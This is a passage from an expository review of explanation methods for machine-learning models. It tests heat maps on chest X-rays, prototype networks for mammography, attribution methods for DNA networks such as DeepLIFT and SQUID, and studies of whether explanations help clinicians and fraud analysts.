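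The best combination was Grad-CAM on a convolutional network called DenseNet121. Its average overlap with the reference was 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and it pointed to the right place 29.4% less often. The gap depended heavily on the finding. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower, but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists at pointing to the right place for any finding. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, and their highest average overlap with the reference was only 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

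Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated and irregular findings. The heat map's low resolution is a likely reason. On an X-ray of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, each cell of Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid covered about 143 × 143 pixels, which is too coarse to trace a small nodule or a thin tube.

The network was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM pointed to them only 36% of the time. Either the network relied on something else in the image, as the smile classifier relied on neckties, or Grad-CAM misrepresented what the network used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot determine which explanation is correct. It does show that a doctor should not use the heat map as an outline of the disease.

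### The weight-randomisation check

A group led by Julius Adebayo introduced a check in 2018 that needs no outlines. A network's ability to detect pneumonia depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers destroys that ability, so a faithful heat map should change. In the cascading version, the analyst randomises the layers one at a time, starting nearest the output, and recalculates the heat map after each step. In a related check, the analyst trains a network on shuffled labels. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) cites the group's finding that many popular methods were insensitive to randomised weights or shuffled labels.

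Arun and colleagues applied the cascading randomisation test to their chest X-ray networks. They measured how alike two heat maps were with the structural similarity index, which is 0 for images with no shared structure and 1 for identical ones. A method passed if its heat maps before and after full randomisation were less alike than its heat maps for two randomly chosen X-rays. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both.

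XRAI failed on both, even though it was the best at locating disease. It divides the image into regions before scoring them, and the regions' shapes do not depend on the network's weights, which may be why its heat maps stayed similar. The result suggests that a heat map can mark plausible anatomy without revealing much about what the network learned.

The researchers also compared heat maps from two networks of the same design that they had trained separately. XRAI again scored highest, with average similarities of 0.64 on pneumothorax and 0.84 on pneumonia, while SmoothGrad scored 0.18 and 0.27. These scores are difficult to interpret alongside the randomisation check, because a method that ignored the network would produce the same heat map for both networks and score 1. Two networks may also rely on different features, as in the theorem by Caraker and colleagues, in which case faithful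 heat maps should differ.

Failing the randomisation check is more informative than passing it, as is also true of the tests that Schuster and Boge propose. If a method fails, the doctor would see a similar picture from a network that had learned nothing.

### Faulty cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues avoided the ambiguity in Saporta's test by building networks with a known fault. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

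To confirm the fault, they took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a network faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then compared heat maps from faulty and normal networks using structural similarity. The scores below are for the plain gradient and the hospital tag.

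| Heat maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and normal networks on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row suggests that the gradient can reveal the tag if the user examines a tagged image. But the second row shows that the gradient also highlights the tag when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's heat map matched the tag slightly better than the faulty network's. An engineer who saw a bright tag in a heat map could not tell which network had produced the map.

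The third row represents a user who does not know about the tag and sees only images without it. The heat maps of the two networks differ considerably, but this is little help because the user usually has no normal network for comparison, and heat maps can differ at least as much between ordinary training runs, as Arun's results for SmoothGrad show. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals, gave a similarity of 0.75 on the hand X-rays, so the faulty network looked nearly normal. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

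Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible faulty cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, the most influential training images, TCAV scores, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. The median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely", were as follows.

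| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating by one point compared with the normal network, so they may have raised some doubt. But a median rating of 3 is too weak a signal to keep a faulty classifier out of use. The participants were judging dog breeds, though, and radiologists might notice more on an X-ray.

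LIME did reveal an unsuspected cue in Ribeiro's newsgroup experiment, but the post being explained contained the cue. A user who looks at enough X-rays may likewise come across a tagged one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and concludes more hopefully that some post hoc methods may be effective.

### Prototype networks for mammography

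Barnett's group, which included Rudin, built a network that explains its classifications in terms radiologists already use. They started from ProtoPNet, which they and others had designed for tasks such as identifying birds. ProtoPNet learns prototypes, each representing a small part of a training image, and classifies a new image by finding parts that resemble them. The mammography version, IAIA-BL, works in five steps.

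1. Convolutional layers turn the area around a mass into a 14 × 14 grid, with 512 numbers at each position.
2. The network calculates the squared distance d between each position and each prototype, and converts it to a similarity score.
3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest scores on the grid.
4. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of margin: circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes).
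5. A second weighted sum turns the three margin scores into a score for malignancy.

The similarity score is

similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 9 scores 0.11. Only close matches therefore contribute much.

During training, the network pulls parts of each image towards prototypes of the correct class and away from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real training image of the same class. A radiologist can therefore see the part of the new mammogram that matched, the older case it resembles, and the points that the match contributed. The last step is also short enough to print:

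malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

The group first tried ProtoPNet on mammograms without adapting it. The network was highly accurate on the validation images but relied on parts of the image with no relevant medical information. To correct this, a radiologist marked the exact parts of the margin that mattered in 30 images. A new term in the training objective penalised a prototype for responding outside the marked area, or for responding at all to an image of another class. For the other training images, the penalty used the rectangles that radiologists had drawn around each mass.

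Barnett and colleagues kept much of the original design, including the prototype layer, the similarity formula and the replacement of prototypes with real cases. They took the convolutional layers from VGG-16, a network already trained on everyday photographs. The margin types, the annotations and the separate malignancy step were specific to mammography. They also averaged nine matches instead of taking the best one, a new step that they recommend for other prototype networks.

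| Measure | IAIA-BL | Original ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin classification (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Share of the hottest pixels inside the lesion | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Share on the marked part of the margin | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The network therefore classified margins about as well as an ordinary one while focusing much more on the lesion. This is good evidence that the annotations changed its behavior, although the penalty trained it to do almost exactly what the last two rows measure. For malignancy, IAIA-BL scored 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information about each case.

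These results come from fewer than 80 test images. The researchers excluded 620 of their 1,136 masses, mostly because surrounding tissue obscured the margin. IAIA-BL agreed more closely with the radiologist who labelled the margins than radiologists in earlier studies had agreed with each other. But it had learned from that radiologist's labels, so the comparison does not show that it judges margins better than a typical radiologist.

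One drawback of this approach is the annotation it requires. Thirty detailed drawings are manageable, but the network also needed a rectangle and a margin label for every mass, and a hospital would need new labels for another type of finding. *MedicalPatchNet*, a self-explaining network for chest X-rays published in 2026, was trained without outlines on 223,414 images, each with only a list of findings.

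A second objection is that patches IAIA-BL treats as similar may not look alike to a radiologist. It measures distance between lists of 512 numbers, and its training does not require patches with similar numbers to look similar. A patch could match a spiculated prototype because of its contrast or texture rather than its spikes. Each grid position also depends on a much larger area of the mammogram than the patch shown. Barnett's group says the explanation is guaranteed to match the network's reasoning. That is true of the weighted sums, but the convolutional layers that determine similarity remain a black box. The group proposed studies with radiologists as future work, so its results do not show whether the prototypes help anyone make better decisions.

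### Whether explanations help clinicians

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, found in a search that ended in November 2025. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a positive effect.

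That count overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes improvements from the AI prediction itself. For example, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The reviewers count this as a positive result, but the heat map added 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the explanation led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

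A fair test must compare a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports one of the larger such comparisons, with 76 dermatologists. The table lists it with three studies from the review.

| Clinicians | Explanation added to the prediction | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad heat map | 87.7% to 88.5%, not significant |
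| 16 orthopaedists | Coloured heat map | No improvement |
| 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer | Increasingly detailed maps of the tumour | Lower than with the simplest prediction |
| 76 dermatologists | Dermatologist-like explanation | 79.9% to 82.7%, significant |

The dermatology result is encouraging for explanations designed around a specialty, but the effect was small. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

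Some studies report much larger effects from heat maps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM. However, they had already read the same 912 images without it, so the second look may have helped. The heat map also showed them what the network had found, and a prediction alone might have done that just as well. In a working emergency department, 45 physicians who received predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps did not change their diagnoses.

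An explanation should also help a clinician reject a wrong prediction, but only six studies in the review tested safety explicitly. In one, 10 clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. In another, concept scores and prototype explanations increased six clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. A larger experiment outside the main review, with 92 radiologists, found that heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. People had drawn those heat maps by hand, so better heat-map algorithms might not solve the problem.

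Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on similar cases, counterfactuals and medical concepts, though the evidence for these is still limited. In their strongest study of counterfactuals, 118 non-experts preferred them to LIME and relevance propagation. The closest comparison within one specialty comes from prostate scans. In one study, 10 radiologists rated attribution methods poorly, and in another, 10 radiologists found lesions no more accurately with them. In a third, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately when they used interactive explanations based on medical concepts. The studies also differed in design, so the concepts may not account for all of the improvement.

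## DNA models: general formulas adapted to one science

Barnett's group built medical knowledge into the network, whereas researchers who study gene regulation have mostly put their knowledge of DNA into the explanation method. Their approach makes it easier to see which parts of a method are general and which come from the science.

Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of genes. Each binds most readily to a short pattern of letters called a motif, such as TGAGTCA for the factor AP-1. Several kinds of network now predict this activity from the DNA sequence alone. *From conservation scores to language models* credits DeepSEA with pioneering the approach in 2015. DeepSEA took 1,000 letters of DNA and predicted 919 features, such as where transcription factors bind. AlphaGenome, a recent model that *TPCAV* describes, takes about a million letters.

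These networks usually receive each position as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Biologists want to use these networks to learn which motifs control a gene, how the motifs affect one another, and what a mutation would do.

### Mutating every position

The most direct method is in silico mutagenesis, or making mutations in the computer. The analyst changes one letter at a time to each of the three alternatives, runs the network on each altered sequence, and records the change in output. This is occlusion applied to a single position, except that the analyst doesn't have to invent a value for "absent", because the replacement is another real letter. *Transformer models in genomics* notes that such methods come closest to what experimenters mean by the effect of a variant.

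Testing every single-letter mutation in a sequence of 200 letters takes 600 extra runs. Testing every pair of mutations would take 179,100. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* calls this growth a combinatorial explosion. Testing single mutations can also miss redundant motifs. If either of two binding sites is enough to activate a gene, mutating only one changes nothing, as in the OR model.

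### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed DeepLIFT partly to handle this redundancy. The method compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on a reference input, which plays the role of a baseline. For a neuron with a single input, the basic rule, called Rescale, is

multiplier = change in the neuron's output / change in its input

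with both changes taken relative to the reference. The multipliers combine across layers as gradients do, so one backward pass is enough. The resulting scores add up to the whole change in the network's output.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 1 when a binding site is present, and the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if either site is present. Going from the reference (0,0) to the input (1,1), the quantity 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls by 2, while the neuron max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) falls by 1. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 0.5, so each site gets a score of 0.5. The gradient and single mutations give both sites a score of 0.

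Rescale can fail when the output depends on two features together. For a network that computes min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and a reference of zero for both, Rescale gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 2. A second rule, RevealCancel, calculates the effects of positive and negative contributions separately and averages over the order in which they are added, much like a Shapley value. For the same inputs, it gives each a score of 1.

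Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on simulated DNA. They inserted motifs for two transcription factors, GATA1 and TAL1, into random sequences and trained a network to predict whether each motif was present and whether both were. Rescale, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input sometimes failed to show that TAL1 mattered for predicting that both were present. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

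The best combination of rules depended on the data. For handwritten digits, RevealCancel worked best throughout the network. For DNA, the researchers got less noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers. They think these layers act as motif detectors, and that a detector that does not fire has probably received only noise.

The reference also had to change. An all-black image is a natural reference for white digits, but four zeros do not represent any DNA letter. Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence. A shuffled copy has the same letters but usually not the same motifs, so the scores show what the order of the letters contributes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first preprint about DeepLIFT, already covered both genomics and small photographs, using the same algorithm with different settings.

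### Why plain gradients mislead

The gradient at each position in a DNA sequence has four components, one for each letter. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) shows that part of this gradient is arbitrary, because the four inputs at a position always add up to 1 in real data.

To see why, take any network and add this term to its output:

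c × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so the new network gives the same outputs as the old one on all training and test data. But all four components of its gradient are larger by c. The data cannot determine c, and its value may depend on the random initial weights.

The correction subtracts the mean over the four letters:

corrected gradient = gradient − mean of its four components

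Suppose the gradient for A, C, G and T at one position is (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Subtracting the mean, 0.6, gives a corrected gradient of (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0.0). If the sequence has a T at this position, the score shown in a heat map of the actual letters drops from 0.6 to 0, because the T's original score came entirely from the arbitrary part of the gradient.

The predicted effect of changing the T to an A is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 before the correction and 0.3 − 0.0 = 0.3 after it. The correction therefore helps people who read motifs from a heat map, but it does not change mutation effects calculated by subtracting one letter's gradient from another's.

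Majdandzic and colleagues measured the problem by the angle between the gradient and the plane of inputs that add up to 1. In the example, the angle is about 73 degrees. In their networks, the angle exceeded 60 degrees at roughly 5% to 15% of positions and 30 degrees at 20% to 40%.

They then trained four network designs 50 times each on synthetic sequences with known motifs. The correction consistently brought the heat maps closer to the true motifs on three measures, and they call the improvement substantial. This held for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients. For real data, they used the average heat map of 50 networks as a stand-in for the truth and found improvements at positions with large angles. Their pictures of motifs from real data are weaker evidence, because for several networks they chose sequences where the correction gave a compelling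 result. They also warn that the effect can be subtle in individual cases and that other sources of noise remain.

The correction for DNA also applies to proteins, which have 20 letters instead of four, and to any other input in which one of several numbers is 1 and the rest are 0. It does not apply to photographs, because their pixel values have no fixed sum.

### How SQUID works

SQUID draws more on genetics. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* as a three-step generalisation of LIME.

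1. Make 100,000 mutated copies of a sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%. A stretch of 200 letters then has about 20 mutations per copy.
2. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
3. Fit a surrogate model to the recorded outputs.

Geneticists run similar experiments in the laboratory, where they measure the activity of thousands of mutated sequences at once. Seitz and colleagues took the mutation rate from these experiments, and the surrogate from MAVE-NN, a program for analysing them. The surrogate has two stages:

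φ = θ₀ + Σ θ(position, letter)

predicted output = g(φ)

The sum adds one number for the letter at each position. These numbers are the explanation, and an analyst can draw them as a heat map. SQUID fits them together with the function g, which is a flexible curve. It also estimates how widely the network's outputs scatter around the curve, since the scatter often differs between high and low activity.

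SQUID uses the curve because biological effects level off. Suppose the output is 4, and either of two mutations reduces it to 0 by destroying a binding site. With both mutations, the output is still 0. A weighted sum fitted to these four cases gives each mutation an effect of −2 and predicts 3, 1, 1 and −1. SQUID can give each mutation an effect of −4, so that φ is 4, 0, 0 and −4, and use a curve that stays flat below zero, which makes all four predictions correct.

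A pairwise version captures interactions by adding a number for every combination of letters at two positions. For 100 positions, the additive version has 400 such numbers and the pairwise version has 79,200 more. Seitz and colleagues had computational difficulties with the pairwise version beyond about 100 letters. Even the additive version needs far more runs than in silico mutagenesis, so they recommend SQUID for close study of particular sequences, such as those linked to a disease, rather than the whole genome.

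### What the surrogate from genetics adds

Seitz and colleagues compared SQUID with a version of LIME that lacks the curve and the model of scatter but is otherwise equivalent, so the comparison isolates what the surrogate contributes. For one representative sequence containing an AP-1 site, the squared correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the network's was 0.58 for LIME's weighted sum and 0.86 for SQUID. SQUID's advantage held across 50 sequences.

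They also checked whether each method shows the same motif wherever a transcription factor's binding site occurs in the genome. For several transcription factors and three networks, SQUID's heat maps varied less between sites than those of in silico mutagenesis, the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for deep networks). Consistency is only indirect evidence that a heat map is accurate, because uninformative heat maps can be consistent too, and real binding preferences can change with the surrounding DNA.

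A test against laboratory measurements is more convincing. Other researchers had measured the effects of nearly all single-letter mutations in 15 stretches of DNA linked to disease. Seitz and colleagues correlated each method's scores with those measurements and averaged the correlations over the 15 stretches. None of the networks had been trained on these data.

| Network | Gradient | In silico mutagenesis | Weighted sum | SQUID |
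|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.273 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

SQUID was best on all three networks, and the differences were statistically significant. But in silico mutagenesis alone achieves at least half of SQUID's improvement over the gradient. The curve and the model of scatter add a little over 0.03 to each correlation. Majdandzic's correction would not change the gradient column, because these scores are differences between letters.

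In silico mutagenesis gives the network's exact prediction for each mutation, so if SQUID agrees better with laboratory measurements, it does so by departing from those predictions. Seitz and colleagues attribute the better agreement to smoothing, since a surrogate fitted to 100,000 sequences averages out erratic jumps in the network's output. Smoothing helps a biologist who wants to know the effect of a mutation, but it might not help an engineer looking for faults in the network, because an erratic jump could be the fault.

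### How the surrogate changes the biology

In the pairwise version, the surrogate's form can change whether an interaction is positive or negative. Seitz and colleagues applied this version to a sequence with three likely AP-1 sites. Without the curve, every pair of sites had a positive interaction, meaning that damage to both sites did less harm than expected from the separate effects. With the curve, some interactions were positive and others were negative.

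The researchers explain that the network's output fell quickly after the loss of one site and then levelled off. A surrogate without a curve can represent this only by adding positive interactions everywhere. The researchers had chosen this sequence and 49 others because they contained pairs of AP-1 sites. Across all 50, the surrogates with a curve matched the network better on new mutated copies, which supports the version with mixed signs. A biologist who used the simpler surrogate would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the sites work together, even with the same network and mutations.

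SQUID can also look for rules that hold beyond a single sequence. The researchers placed binding sites for two transcription factors, Nanog and Sox2, 0 to 32 letters apart in random DNA. The interaction between the sites rose and fell as the distance increased, with a period matching the turns of the DNA double helix. Nobody had built this helical structure into the surrogate.

### Later tools and an independent audit

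*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues) presents SEAM, which makes a heat map for each of many mutated copies of a sequence and groups similar maps together. This can reveal a few mutations that switch a sequence from one mechanism to another. Many networks predict a whole profile of activity along the DNA, and analysts usually have to reduce that profile to one number before making a heat map. PISA instead produces a separate map for each position in the profile.

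Software developers are also making these methods reusable within genomics. OmniGenBench, a toolkit for genomic models, includes its own version of SQUID. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) describes a toolkit for "everything-but-the-model".

Almost all the evidence for SQUID comes from its developers. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, independently audited five other methods: DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how positions affect one another. They used three large DNA networks and five transcription factors, and checked the heat maps against binding sites that experiments had located.

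The methods often disagreed. The average rank correlation between any two methods was at most 0.37. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had the most overlap in their 20 most important positions, sharing about 13. Zhou and colleagues report that no two methods agreed on even half of the top 20, but they misread their measure, which divides the shared positions by all the positions on either list. Its highest value was 0.494.

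On one of the networks, the methods located binding sites reasonably well for CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif. The median overlap with the true site was above 0.5 for every method. For MAX, which the researchers included as another easy case, the median overlap was only 0.2 to 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all the heat maps missed the site.

The failures on SP1 and TBP may be due to the network rather than the explanation methods. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a network could predict binding from the overall mix of letters without recognising the motif. A faithful heat map would then spread its scores across the sequence. When Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the highest-scoring positions first, the predicted probability of binding stayed near 1 for every method, so there may have been no small set of important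 positions to find. Nagai and colleagues point out more generally that a misleading interpretation can come from a poor model rather than a poor explanation method.

Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that applied explanation methods in genomics and related fields. They found that 86% used a single method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and fewer than 3% tested them in the laboratory. A manual check of 100 papers agreed with the language model 98% of the time. The search terms also covered proteins and gene-expression data, so the figures are not limited to DNA networks. They still suggest that many published heat maps have had little testing, even though biologists can check an explanation by experiment more easily than most other users of these methods can.

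### Whether DNA needs its own algorithm

SQUID adapts a general explanation method to genetics. Like LIME, it perturbs the input, queries the model and fits a simpler one. In the terms of Han's framework, geneticists chose a neighbourhood and a class of simple models, which they took from their own field. SQUID outperformed general methods on biological tests, but because it shares LIME's procedure, this does not prove that each field needs its own explanation method. The geneticists did not need access to the network's internals, and SQUID runs on any DNA network whose output an analyst can reduce to one number.

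Some of these additions may also be useful elsewhere, because effects level off in many fields. For instance, a credit model's predicted probability cannot go above 1, so a surrogate with a curve might describe the model better than LIME's weighted sum does. Someone would have to test this, but nothing in the formula for g depends on DNA.

The case for specialisation is stronger for knowledge than for algorithms. Without the curve, the AP-1 sites appeared to interact in the wrong way, and a general-purpose default would not have revealed the error. Nagai and colleagues conclude that no single method fully explains these networks, and recommend using heat maps to suggest hypotheses and simulated experiments to test them. Removing a motif tests whether the network's prediction depends on it, and inserting it into random sequences tests whether it is enough by itself. The same two questions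 distinguished AND from OR, but a biologist has to decide which motif to remove or insert and what counts as a neutral background.

Other fields may find this harder to copy. Geneticists had experiments on mutated sequences, and equations for analysing them, before anyone applied either to a neural network. A radiologist can likewise grey out part of a mammogram and run the network on the altered image, but has no comparable equation for how the parts of a mass combine to indicate cancer.

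## Fraud review: one set of explanations tested twice

An online retailer eventually learns which of its past orders were fraudulent, so researchers can check whether an explanation helped someone judge them. Two experiments did this with the same retailer, the same model and the same three professional fraud analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the original. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2022) describes the second, which repeated the first under conditions closer to the analysts' everyday work. Several researchers worked on both.

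The experiments test LIME, SHAP and a third method, TreeInterpreter, as tools for people who make decisions. The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, so the experiments provide no evidence about deep networks in particular.

### The analysts' task

The model gives each card transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves orders that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review most of the rest. These are hard cases, usually ones the model can't clearly classify as fraudulent or legitimate. For each order, analysts see the addresses, the items, details of the customer's browser and location, and the history of the card or account.

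Both experiments used LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter traces an order's path down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in predicted risk at the splits that use it. Of the model's 111 features, the analysts saw the six with the largest scores, described in plain language and colored red if they raised the risk or green if they lowered it. All three methods had the same display, so differences in appearance could not affect the results. Jesus and colleagues ran the two tree methods with their default settings but had to adjust LIME.

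### The experiment with half the orders fraudulent

Jesus's group sampled orders from the review band so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first judged orders using only the transaction data, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation added too.

| What analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
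| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% with the data alone to 51%, barely better than the 50% they would have achieved by approving every order. This drop was significant only by the study's lenient standard (p = 0.08, with a threshold of 0.1). Adding explanations recovered part of the loss, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the sample size for the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

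The methods often gave different reasons for the same score. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features on average, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features throughout the experiment, and one feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations. Jesus and colleagues suggest that this repetition is why the analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly. Yet accuracy did not differ significantly among the three methods.

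### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but approving a stolen card costs a retailer more than declining a genuine one, and a mistake on a $1,000 order costs more than one on a $10 order. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned:

regret = [ (β + δλ) × D + α × F ] / [ (1 + λ) × L ]

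Here D is the total value of legitimate orders that the analyst declined, F is the value of fraudulent orders that the analyst approved, and L is the value of all legitimate orders. The other symbols describe the business:

- λ = 3: a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current order.
- β = 0.5: the chance that declining a genuine order loses the sale, since the customer may pay another way.
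- δ = 0.1: the chance that it loses the customer for good.
- α = 3: the cost of approving a fraudulent order, as a multiple of its value. It covers the refund, the lost goods, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The paper lists α as −3 because it treats the cost as negative revenue.)

Declining a genuine order therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraudulent one costs 3 times its value.

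Suppose there are five orders of $100 each and one is fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 4 × $400 = $1,600. An analyst who catches the fraud but declines one genuine order loses $80, a regret of 5%. An analyst who approves all five loses $300, a regret of 18.75%. Both are right about four of the five orders, so both have an accuracy of 80%. If the fraudulent order were for $1,000, the second analyst's regret would rise to 187.5%, with the same accuracy.

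The researchers chose these settings using data and the analysts' advice, and their findings held when they varied the settings. Another retailer could keep the formula but would need its own settings.

### The experiment at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe's group kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and showed the analysts 500 orders under each condition. Analysts could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed the senior colleague would always decide correctly but take ten minutes.

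They added two placebo conditions. The display highlighted six random features in one and irrelevant details in the other, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address. If these worked as well as the real explanations, any benefit would come from having something to look at, whatever it contained.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
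|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

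None of the explanation methods significantly changed regret compared with the score alone. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, because analysts using it declined few genuine orders but missed a lot of fraud. Accuracy is particularly misleading at this fraud rate, since approving every order would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than the analysts reached under any condition.

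Decisions took an average of 51 seconds with the score alone and 58 to 67 seconds with a real explanation. The slowdown was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. These averages include ten minutes for each escalation. The score saved 28 seconds per decision compared with the data alone, about 22 of them because analysts escalated fewer orders. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds compared with the score alone, 6 of them because analysts escalated about five more orders per 500. They spent the other 10 seconds at their own screens, perhaps because they had more to read.

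### Confidence without better decisions

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Adding real explanations raised this by more than another ten percentage points, but regret did not improve. A retailer that judged the explanations by its analysts' ratings would have concluded that they worked.

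The analysts noticed when an explanation was meaningless. In the placebo conditions, their confidence fell to about the same level as with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they had no explanation. But they did not escalate more orders, and their regret was similar. Their ratings therefore measured something about the explanations other than how much they helped.

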